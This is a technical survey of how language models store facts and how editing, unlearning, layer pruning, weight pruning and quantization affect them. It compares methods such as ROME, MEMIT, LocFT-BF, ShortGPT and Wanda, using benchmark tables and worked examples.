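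The largest gain from tracing, 3.2 points, came from fact forcing with fine-tuning. Fact forcing uses the same noisy input and target answer as causal tracing, so a link was most likely to appear there. It has little practical use, since users don't ask models about subjects hidden by random noise. Even in this variant, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following each fact's trace. Tracing added almost nothing when erasing or amplifying a fact, the two tasks where knowing its location would seem most useful.

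These results are about the choice of layer for a particular fact. They don't undermine the other main finding from causal tracing, that the last token of the subject's name matters.

### Overriding a fact from another layer

The residual stream is a running sum, so an edit can change the answer without changing the weights that normally supply it. Suppose layers 10 to 14 add information at "Tower" that eventually favors "Paris" over "Rome" by 4 logits. An edit to layer 6 could add a vector that favors "Rome" by 10 logits. If the later layers still contribute their 4 logits for "Paris", the net effect favors "Rome" by 6 logits.

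ROME finds such a vector almost automatically because its search for the target value accounts for whatever the later layers will add. An edit above layer 14 can work the same way if attention has yet to carry the information from "Tower" to the end of the prompt. Edits in the last layer probably failed because there was no later attention to carry it.

Hase and colleagues summarize their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They didn't test this hypothesis directly, and they find it surprising because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

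Later fine-tuning experiments fit the hypothesis. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) inserted 1,000 zsRE facts into Llama 3 8B at each of 160 locations (five choices of weights in each of 32 layers), and did the same in Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Training almost any part of any layer gave near-perfect success on the original questions.

The location did affect the quality of the edits. Edits to early layers, around 3 to 8, succeeded most often on rephrased questions, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. The models best kept their general abilities when the researchers trained a single MLP matrix in a later layer. They chose layer 22 for Llama and layer 6 for Qwen by trying the alternatives, without tracing any facts.

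### Editing the lookup stage

An override leaves the old answer in the network, so a different kind of question might still bring it out. That is a serious problem for unlearning, which aims to remove private or dangerous information so that no prompt can recover it.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. In their tests, edits based on it and similar methods often did no better than updating the whole model. They attribute this to how these methods score components, which is by their effect on the final output. Such scores favor the parts that extract an answer and put it into the requested format over the MLP blocks that first retrieve information about the subject.

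They targeted the retrieval step instead. For a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport after each layer, then selected the MLP blocks in the layers where accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact answers are too varied for such a probe, so they used patching to find the components that directly affect the answer's logit, then selected the MLP blocks that act through those components.

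The researchers fine-tuned the selected blocks in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B to give new answers while preserving other facts and ordinary text. As controls, they also trained random components, random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks and the whole model.

In one task, models were edited to assign 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport, then tested with multiple-choice questions instead of sentence completion. Only edits to the lookup blocks carried over meaningfully to the new format. Models edited there chose the assigned sport more often than models edited at other locations, by a margin of more than 40%.

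Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. One athlete's sport doesn't reveal another's, so a model that regains the answers for the second half probably still had them in some form. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup blocks. After the tracing-based edits, probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers.

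The random-block control makes this better evidence that localization helps than most editing papers offer. But the advantage depended on the task. When the researchers edited the model to identify every athlete in one sport as a golfer, most localizations performed about equally well. The retraining test was informative only for the first task, because relearning was too easy in the golf task and too hard with CounterFact. The method also looks for a stage of recall that many facts share, so its success doesn't support the idea that a trace can find the best layer for each fact.

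### What happens when the edited model writes freely

Most of the high scores for editing come from lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a more realistic test, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in three established question-answering datasets. They edited a model to correct its wrong answers, one at a time, and then let it write its own answer to each question. Across six editing methods, Llama 2 7B gave the corrected answer only 38.5% of the time, while papers on editing typically report about 96%.

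The new questions were somewhat harder, but the main cause was the scoring. The usual test uses teacher forcing, which means it supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step. If the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that would have started with "Marie" can still get credit for "Conrad", because the test has already supplied "Wilhelm". The usual test also cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model would have added.

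The researchers changed these conditions step by step for 3,000 QAEdit questions in Llama 3 8B. The table also includes FT-M, which fine-tunes an MLP layer, and WISE, which stores edits in an added memory module.

| Conditions (each row keeps the changes above it) | FT-M (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | WISE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| A task instruction comes before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
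| The model continues from its own output | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| Another language model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| The output runs to a natural stopping point | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

The last change caused the largest drop. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something irrelevant or false. An application could hide some of these failures by cutting answers short, so the bottom row partly measures whether a model stops in time. But even the scores in the row above it are about 20 to 40 points lower than on the usual test.

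### Many realistic edits in a row

Success rates also fall much more steeply over successive edits under these conditions. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit corrections one after another in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. By the end, ROME and MEMIT succeeded on at most 0.2% of the corrections in any model, while WISE succeeded on 6% to 20%.

FT-M did best, with success rates of 53.1%, 45.4% and 22.9%, but it badly damaged the models. On questions unrelated to the edits, its score for preserving the original answers was at most 20.4%, and only 0.4% in Llama 3 8B. GRACE, which stores corrections outside the original weights, preserved all the original answers to unrelated questions but gave the corrected answer at most 2.2% of the time.

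In a smaller experiment, the researchers applied MEMIT to five batches of 20 questions and retested every batch after each step. Later edits overwrote earlier ones, and the new edits worked less and less well. The researchers also tried larger batches in Llama 3 8B. Combining all the edits into one MEMIT calculation helped, but in that model no method reached 30% success at 1,000 edits with any batch size. These results predate the more stable sequential methods from 2026, and the published gains of those methods would be easier to interpret if researchers tested them the same way.

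### Consequences that don't follow

Editing one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place it in Italy and give directions from the Colosseum rather than the Louvre. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. MQuAKE (2023) tests them with questions that chain several facts, and RippleEdits (2024) tests a wider range of implications. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) cites both benchmarks as evidence that models can recall edited facts but fail to use them in multi-step reasoning.

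One possible reason is that ROME's edit trains only the tower's city, and the model may store its country separately. The term in ROME's loss that preserves the model's general description of the tower may also block changes that should follow from the new city.

Dai and colleagues study a related failure in fine-tuned models. They trained six Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on biomedical and academic facts that were almost entirely new to them. One pair of training questions covered the facts that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug Mecasermin targets it. The researchers then tested whether the models could name the drug that targets proteins expressed in embryos. After training, the models recalled at least 97% of the individual facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that required combining them.

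The researchers propose that fine-tuning stores the new information in early or late layers, while the middle layers combine facts, so the second lookup can't use it. In their account, once the model answers the training questions correctly, the loss is close to zero and training no longer pushes the information into the middle layers.

To test this, they used a form of patching that needs no correct run for comparison. They copied the residual stream vectors at the name of the first entity ("embryo" in the example) from one layer to another in the same model and prompt, then let the model continue from there. They repeated this for every pair of layers. If a copied vector leads to the right answer, the model already had the information but wasn't using it where it was needed.

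| Chained biomedical questions answered (%) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 7.8 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Prompted to reason in two steps | 13.2 | 28.8 | 39.0 |
| Patched with vectors from an unrelated question | 15.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 |
| Patched with its own vectors, best pair of layers | 44.0 | 54.2 | 50.4 |

The most successful patches moved vectors from early or late layers into the middle ones, as the hypothesis predicts. Vectors from the original training question produced a similar pattern across pairs of layers (a correlation of 0.80), so the useful information doesn't come from the wording of the test question.

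However, the figures in the last row are upper limits, because they count a question as answered if any pair of layers works, and a 36-layer model has 1,296 pairs. The unrelated vectors went only into the layer they came from, which gives 36 chances, so the comparison overstates the advantage of the model's own vectors.

A training experiment avoids this problem. Dai and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the entity's vector in a middle layer, $h^m$, toward its vector in a later layer, $h^s$:

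$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\frac{\|h_i^m - h_i^s\|^2}{\|h_i^s\|^2}$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the entity's name, and training treats the later vector as a fixed target. With $\lambda = 1$, accuracy on chained questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen 2.5 3B and from 13.2% to 15.7% in Llama 3.2 3B, without patching at test time. Applying the penalty to the tokens just before the name had no effect.

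These gains show that the diagnosis can guide training, but the benefit doesn't depend on moving information from a late layer to an earlier one. In pilot runs with the Qwen model, pulling layer 18 toward the earlier layer 11 worked about as well as the reverse (15.9% and 15.3%, against 10.2% for ordinary fine-tuning). Prompting the 3B model to reason in two steps also scored higher than the new training method, although the two evaluations differ slightly. And since all the experiments use fine-tuning, they don't show whether facts inserted by ROME or MEMIT fail for the same reason.

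### Fine-tuning done properly

Many editing papers treat fine-tuning as a weak baseline. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) had already reported that small changes, including training only on the tokens of the new answer, let fine-tuning match or outperform specialized editors when there are many edits. Yang and colleagues traced much of fine-tuning's poor reputation to the order of training. Editing papers usually train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move to the next without returning, whereas ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set several times.

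The researchers compared two ways of teaching Llama 3 8B 1,000 zsRE facts, split into five groups. When they trained on one fact at a time, success on the first group had fallen to 51% by the end, compared with 96% on the last. When they made repeated passes over all the facts, every group finished between 97% and 99%. Updating the weights on small batches rather than single facts then greatly reduced the damage to general abilities.

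The paper's method, LocFT-BF, combines both changes and trains only one chosen location. The next table shows results after 3,000 zsRE edits, scored with the realistic procedure from *The Mirage of Model Editing*. General ability is average accuracy on five benchmarks, including math and translation.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: edits (%) | Llama 3 8B: rephrased (%) | Llama 3 8B: general ability (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B: edits (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B: rephrased (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B: general ability (%) |
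|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 57.3 | – | – | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 39.6 | 32.1 | 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 22.7 | 55.9 | 40.1 | 19.8 | 59.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 54.6 | 47.6 | 60.7 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 98.9 | 74.4 | 59.1 |

LocFT-BF took less than a second per edit, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit took roughly ten seconds. It also inserted 100,000 facts into Qwen 2.5 72B, with 99.8% success on the original questions and 57.6% on rephrased ones. The model's general ability fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

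CounterFact was harder because its rephrased prompts begin with unrelated text. LocFT-BF scored 33.2% on these prompts in Llama and 11.8% in Qwen, compared with MEMIT's 48.5% and 40.9%. MEMIT and AlphaEdit prepare for such prompts by using random openings during editing. Yang and colleagues report that LocFT-BF scores higher than both when it does the same.

The comparison favors fine-tuning in one respect, because LocFT-BF trains on all 3,000 facts repeatedly while the sequential editors must process them in order. To update a deployed model this way, an engineer would keep every past edit and retrain on the growing set. Yang and colleagues think this takes little enough compute to be practical. An organization that can collect its corrections has little reason to accept the losses of sequential editing.

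The main comparison also doesn't test specificity, such as whether the model still places the Louvre in Paris after an edit. Scores on general benchmarks can stay stable while facts about similar subjects change. Specificity was the weakest point of fine-tuning in the ROME experiments. Those experiments made one edit at a time, so the new training order can't explain that result.

### Putting the fact in the prompt

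Engineers can also leave the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, either every time or after retrieving it from a database. Yang and colleagues did not test this approach, though they acknowledge that it may do better on question answering. The table compares LocFT-BF only with other methods that store the edit in the model, so there is no score for retrieval on the same 3,000 questions.

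Retrieving facts from a database would avoid several of these failures. Adding a fact to the database doesn't change the weights, so thousands of corrections can't gradually damage the model. Retrieval should also help with chained questions, because every layer can use a fact in the prompt, just as it can use a written reasoning step. The database still has to supply the right fact for each step, though.

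Retrieval has its own drawbacks. Each retrieved passage lengthens the prompt, and a failed search leaves the model with its old answer. The model may also follow what it memorized even when the prompt contradicts it. Zhang and colleagues describe work that traced such conflicts to particular attention heads and suppressed those heads while the model ran, which would be another use for localization. Retrieval can't replace editing for unlearning, because the old information stays in the weights.

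## Which parts of a model can be removed?

An engineer can edit a fact without knowing exactly where it is in the model, because a change to one layer can override a fact supplied by another. Deleting part of a model requires more care, because whatever that part did is lost unless other parts do the same job or further training restores it.

### Layers that barely change the residual stream

A model with one layer missing passes the residual stream on unchanged at that point. If the missing layer would have added little, the next layer still gets nearly the input it expects. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, turned this into a score called Block Influence:

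$$BI_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h^{l-1}\cdot h^{l}}{\|h^{l-1}\|\,\|h^{l}\|}\right]$$

Here $h^{l-1}$ and $h^l$ are the residual stream vectors before and after layer $l$ at the same token, and the average is over many tokens. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which equals 1 when both vectors point in the same direction, so a layer that leaves the direction unchanged scores 0.

Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream. If the stream also has length 1, the similarity is 0.71 and the score is 0.29. If the stream has length 10, the same addition gives a similarity of 0.995 and a score of 0.005. Men and colleagues argue that in most current models the stream grows with depth while each layer's output stays about the same size, so deeper layers tend to have low scores. But the score doesn't measure how much an addition affects the answer, and a small addition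 can change it from "Paris" to "Rome".

The researchers ran each model on text from books, ranked the layers and deleted the lowest-scoring ones without further training. The table compares removing nine of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B with two other methods that removed about the same share of the parameters. LaCo merges similar layers, and LLM-Pruner uses gradients to remove smaller structures within layers.

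| Llama 2 7B, about 27% of parameters removed | MMLU (multiple choice) | HellaSwag (multiple choice) | XSum (written summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 45.4 | 71.3 | 19.4 |
| ShortGPT | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.7 |
| LaCo | 26.5 | 55.7 | 15.6 |
| LLM-Pruner | 23.3 | 56.5 | 11.5 |

After pruning with ShortGPT, the model kept nearly all of its accuracy on MMLU but could hardly write a summary. With LaCo, it could still summarize but lost much of its MMLU accuracy. ShortGPT did less damage to summarization in the larger Llama 2 13B, whose XSum score fell from 23.5 to 17.6 after ten of its 40 layers were removed.

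Men and colleagues also removed nine layers from a quantized Llama 2 7B. The model processed 19% more tokens per second and its MMLU score stayed at 43%, but its perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8. Checking only MMLU would have missed the severe damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed a continuous block of layers. They chose the block that changed the direction of the residual stream least, then repaired the model with a small amount of fine-tuning, which they call healing. MMLU accuracy in the Llama 2 models stayed fairly flat until they had removed 45% to 55% of the layers, then dropped to chance. The drop came at about 35% in Mistral 7B and 20% in an early Qwen family.

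One simple pruning rule is to delete the deepest layers but keep the last one, which requires no measurements. This rule did badly when the pruned model wasn't fine-tuned afterward, but after this fine-tuning, called healing, it worked almost as well as using similarity to choose which block of layers to delete. Measuring the layers therefore helps mainly when an engineer can't fine-tune the pruned model.

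The last layer is an exception to the pattern of redundant deep layers. When Men and colleagues deleted it from Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose from 7.6 to 13.4. Deleting only its MLP block raised perplexity to 12.4, while deleting only its attention had almost no effect.

### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Llama 2 70B got worse at GSM8K math problems as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. Men and colleagues suspected that writing is harder for pruned models because small errors accumulate from token to token. To test this kind of explanation, Gromov and colleagues had the pruned model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range of pruning, so they concluded that deep layers matter more for computation than for long outputs. The test was weak, though, because writing out the reasoning had already lowered the unpruned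 model's score from about 69% to 43%.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) gives better evidence that pruning damages the computation itself. The researchers removed single layers from Llama and Qwen models and tested them on 200 arithmetic problems that required no written reasoning. Accuracy fell substantially when the removed layer was near the middle of the network. Removals that hurt arithmetic also tended to hurt performance on GSM8K, while summarization suffered less. This fits the earlier finding that middle-layer heads and late MLP blocks perform much of the computation in arithmetic. A score that favors deleting middle and late layers is likely to remove some of these components.

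Removing layers can also disrupt long reasoning. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found that models with one or two layers removed often got stuck in loops. On one math problem, the pruned model found the right candidate answer early, then kept rechecking the same invalid cases. Letting such a model write more no longer improved its answers, and that improvement is the main reason to use a reasoning model.

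*Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) measures accuracy and length in a reasoning model pruned with a method called RAC-S.

| Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in average length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −1.9 | +107% |
| MATH-500 | −3.1 | +15.5% |
| AIME | −14.0 | +24.8% |

On GSM8K, the average solution length rose from 386 to 799 tokens, and most of the increase came from solutions that the model finished. Even if pruning reduced the compute per token by 20%, these easy problems would take about 1.7 times as much compute to solve as before. On AIME, the share of solutions cut off at the length limit rose by 13 percentage points, so some of the lost accuracy probably comes from answers that the model never reached. A second pruning method, CSD, shortened the reasoning by 8% relative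 to RAC-S on GSM8K, but not on AIME.

### Low-rank weight matrices

Engineers can also keep every layer and simplify the matrices inside it. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from the largest to the smallest:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Keeping only the first $r$ pieces gives the closest matrix of rank $r$ to the original. An $m \times n$ matrix holds $mn$ numbers, while $r$ pieces need about $r(m+n)$. For a typical MLP matrix of 4,096 by 11,008, storing the pieces instead saves memory only if $r$ is below about 2,985, which means dropping more than a quarter of the 4,096 pieces.

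Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found that reducing the rank of MLP matrices in late layers could make some models more accurate on certain questions. They called the method LASER, short for layer-selective rank reduction. In their account, the components with small singular values, which the method removes, often favor common words or wrong answers of the right type, and these compete with the correct answer. They chose the layer and rank by trying combinations on labelled examples, not by first working out where the model stores facts. Better accuracy on such questions doesn't show that the model still writes well, because low-rank matrices can lead it to drop small words such as "of" and "the".

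### Weights used for memorized text

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied which weights a model uses to recite memorized text, and what else depends on those weights. They measured curvature, which is how sharply the model's loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. A single memorized passage usually has some directions of high curvature, because a small change to the right weights disrupts the recitation. These directions differ from passage to passage, so they look nearly flat when curvature is averaged over many texts, while directions that matter for many texts stay curved.

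To estimate the average curvature for a matrix $W$, the researchers collected its inputs $a$ and the gradients $g$ of the loss at its output. They then computed two covariance matrices, $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. If $G$ has eigenvectors $u_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and $A$ has eigenvectors $v_j$ with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, each pair of eigenvectors gets two numbers:

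$$C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j, \qquad \Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i\mu_j$$

The coefficient $C_{ij}$ measures how much of $W$ lies along a pair of eigenvectors, one from $G$ and one from $A$, and the product of their eigenvalues estimates the curvature there. The edit keeps the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, sets $C_{ij}$ to zero for the rest and rebuilds the matrix. If $G$ has eigenvalues 9 and 1 and $A$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, the four products are 36, 9, 4 and 1. The largest is 72% of the total, so an edit that keeps 60% of the curvature would keep only that pair.

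Merullo and colleagues applied this edit to three late layers (23 to 25) of OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose training text is public. They kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in each layer. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which learns which individual weights to switch off to make the model forget chosen passages.

| OLMo 2 7B (%) | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
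|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Boolean logic | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| TriviaQA with the source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| TriviaQA from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| PopQA, facts from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

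The curvature edit mostly preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions from a supplied text, but it harmed arithmetic and recall of facts. In one GSM8K problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the unedited model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts fell most. Accuracy at naming the person who runs a company fell by 78% relative to the unedited model, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points.

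BalancedSubnet suppressed the training passages almost as well and harmed arithmetic and recall much less. So suppressing those passages doesn't require losing a third of the model's accuracy on GSM8K. But BalancedSubnet learned from examples of such passages, and it left most of the quotations intact.

The curvature measurements also gave little advantage over cutting small singular values in a single layer. In the same model, that simpler edit reduced exact recitation to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations, with slightly lower perplexity. The curvature edit did clearly better on quotations only in a 1-billion-parameter model, where it reduced recitation to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit.

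The model may not have memorized its sums. Merullo and colleagues point out that a precise procedure used on few texts would also look flat on average, so we can't tell from the experiment whether models add with separate heuristics or a general method. The results do complicate the idea that early layers hold knowledge and deep layers do the reasoning, because an edit to late layers harmed factual recall but left much of the reasoning intact.

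The edit also doesn't make the model smaller, because the rebuilt matrices keep their size and full rank. Merullo and colleagues suggest that developers might train smaller models specialized for reasoning, but they didn't test this.

### Attention heads that need the whole text

When a model processes a long text, much of its memory can go to the KV cache, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. A model might have 32 layers, eight sets of keys and values per layer, and 128 numbers in each key or value. At two bytes per number, each token then takes up $2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2$ bytes, or about 131 kilobytes. A text of 100,000 tokens needs 13.1 gigabytes, which the model has to read again for every new token it writes.

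Not every attention head uses all of the text. In 2024 Wu and colleagues described retrieval heads, a small share of heads that copy relevant information from far back in the text. When they ablated these heads, models could no longer reliably find a fact placed in a long document. Many other heads attend mainly to nearby tokens and the first few tokens.

DuoAttention, which Xiao and colleagues introduced later that year, builds on this difference. It stores the full KV cache only for heads that need distant text, and for the rest it keeps just the first few tokens and a window of recent ones. If a quarter of the heads in the example above kept everything and the rest kept 500 tokens, the cache for 100,000 tokens would shrink from 13.1 to about 3.3 gigabytes, but the cache for a 500-token text would not shrink at all. A smaller cache also takes less time to read.

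Attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere, often to the first token. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this pattern to find heads that engineers can remove, scoring heads in Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B by how much they attend to the first token. Removing high-scoring heads left accuracy close to its original level, while removing low-scoring heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. The score worked best in deeper layers. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, removing heads with fairly high scores occasionally hurt performance.

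Retrieval heads are probably the clearest example so far of compression guided by knowing what a specific part of a model does. These heads copy from far back in the text, so they need the keys and values of distant tokens. Engineers can discard those keys and values for heads that use only nearby tokens. A low Block Influence score doesn't provide this kind of reason, based on function, for removing a layer.

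The finding about retrieval heads motivated DuoAttention's design, but the method picks heads by a learned importance score rather than by tracing a circuit. The score is one number per head that sets the mix of full and restricted attention, and it is trained on artificial texts that require copying from far back. This training may miss heads that use distant text for other purposes. For example, the parent-reading heads in Qwen3 8B follow references between lines, and restricting them could cut them off from a relevant line outside the recent window.

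### What pruning does to a known circuit

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) examined a circuit that researchers had already mapped in GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Most other tests of pruned models look only at their outputs. The circuit helps the model complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Some of its 26 attention heads detect that "John" appears twice and steer attention away from it, and others, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the end of the prompt.

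The researchers removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons, choosing them at random or by the size of their weights. They didn't retrain the models afterward. They also tested the same models on a second circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

| GPT-2 small, 30% removed | Right name (%) | Later year (%) | Perplexity |
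|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 94.8 | 94.0 | 11.5 |
| Heads, by weight size | 51.4 | 66.1 | 23.4 |
| Heads, at random | 36.4 | 49.9 | 140.1 |
| Neurons, by weight size | 17.7 | 0.2 | 74.6 |
| Neurons, at random | 35.6 | 33.8 | 102.1 |

The name circuit failed in two ways, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka call zeroing and inversion. Zeroing occurred when they removed half of the heads by weight size. The name movers disappeared, and the model chose the right name 45.7% of the time, close to chance. Inversion occurred when they removed 30% of the neurons by weight size. All 26 heads were still in place, but the name movers now copied the wrong name. Two of the most important ones gave "John" 60% and 65% of their attention and "Mary" only 12% and 5%. As a result, the model was wrong far more often than it would have been by guessing.

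The paper attributes inversion to damage to the information that the heads read. Name movers depend on MLP neurons to represent which name is which, so without those neurons they still copy, but from the wrong place. Patching supports the general idea, since removing random heads earlier in the circuit also reversed the name movers' contribution. The details are less certain because this explanation depends on the researchers having removed the neurons with the largest weights, but according to the method section they removed those with the smallest.

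Faumi and Sumanathilaka warn that perplexity can hide such damage, because the inverted model had a lower perplexity than the one with random heads removed. The warning is fair when perplexity is used to rank pruned models, but a rise in perplexity from 11.5 to 74.6 would stop most engineers from using the model, and a direct test of the task also reveals the failure. A model with a reversed circuit and nearly normal perplexity would be harder to detect, but this experiment didn't produce one.

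The study also did not test any remedies. The researchers note that fine-tuning after pruning might repair the circuits, as healing restored some multiple-choice accuracy in models with missing layers. All the results come from one small 2019 model and a single random seed.

### Pruning by weight size and activation statistics

Common methods for removing individual weights don't look for circuits at all. The simplest deletes the smallest weights. Wanda, introduced by Sun and colleagues, also takes into account how strongly each weight's input is usually active. As Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, the score of a weight is

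$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\|x_j\|$$

where $\|x_j\|$ measures the size of input $j$ over a set of sample texts. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 10 scores 1, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 scores only 0.5. Wanda would keep the smaller weight. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the squared score is proportional to the average squared error that deleting the weight adds to the layer's output.

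SparseGPT, by Frantar and Alistarh, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. Suppose a layer's two inputs have the covariance matrix from the ROME example, with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Deleting a weight $w$ on the first input adds an average squared error of $2w^2$. Because the two inputs tend to rise and fall together, adding $w/2$ to the second weight reduces the error to $1.5w^2$. ROME uses the same least-squares reasoning to protect old facts.

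Both methods are designed to preserve each layer's output, regardless of how the model uses it. They may still protect much of a circuit, because weights that carry strong signals tend to score highly. Elluru and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights from the image-processing parts of LLaVA 1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They measured each component's importance by patching before and after pruning, then compared the lists of the 25 most important components. Of the components that appeared on at least one list, 76% appeared on both.

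The features inside those components changed more. About 92% of the extracted features were present in both versions, but their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47. Accuracy on three sets of picture questions fell by six to eight points. Pruning also sharply reduced genuine refusals of harmful requests. Keeping the important components therefore doesn't guarantee that they behave as before.

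Neither circuit study compares Wanda with pruning guided by a circuit. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) uses causal scores to decide what to remove, but it measures only whether the final answer is right. The paper acknowledges that a pruned model could reach a correct answer through worse reasoning. A convincing test would prune the same model to the same size with causal scores and with Wanda, then compare the length and quality of the reasoning as well as the answers. It should also measure speed, because removing a layer saves time on any machine, but scattered zeros in a matrix save time only if the hardware and software can skip them.

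## Which weights must stay precise when a model is stored in few bits?

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Developers usually release models with 16 bits per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. Storing it at 4 bits per weight reduces that to 4 gigabytes, and 2 bits reduces it to 2 gigabytes. Most weights can be rounded coarsely without much harm to the model, but a few can't, and engineers who want to keep those few at 16 bits first have to find them.

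### Rounding a row of weights

Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, describe the basic method, uniform quantization. It takes one row of a weight matrix at a time and spreads $2^N$ evenly spaced levels between the row's smallest and largest weights, where $N$ is the number of bits. The step $\Delta$ between levels, the offset $z$ and the stored integer $q$ are

$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^N - 1}, \qquad z = \mathrm{round}\left(-\frac{w_{\min}}{\Delta}\right), \qquad q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta} + z\right)$$

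with $q$ limited to the range from 0 to $2^N - 1$. When the model runs, the computer converts the integer back to the weight $\Delta(q - z)$.

Two bits give four levels. The table applies the formula to a row of five weights, then repeats the calculation with the last weight changed to 5.8.

| Original weight | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Recovered weight if the last one is 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
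| −0.20 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.07 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

The outlier increases the step from 0.2 to 2.0, and the other four weights all become zero. Even with 4 bits, the step would be 0.4, twice as large as with 2 bits and no outlier. If an engineer stores the 5.8 separately at 16 bits, the step for the remaining weights shrinks to about 0.13.

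GPTQ, a common method from Frantar and colleagues, reduces the damage further. It quantizes a matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns so that the layer's output on sample texts changes as little as possible. In the example with two correlated inputs, if GPTQ rounded the first weight up by $e$, it would lower the second by $e/2$. SparseGPT compensates for deleted weights in the same way.

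### Massive activations and attention sinks

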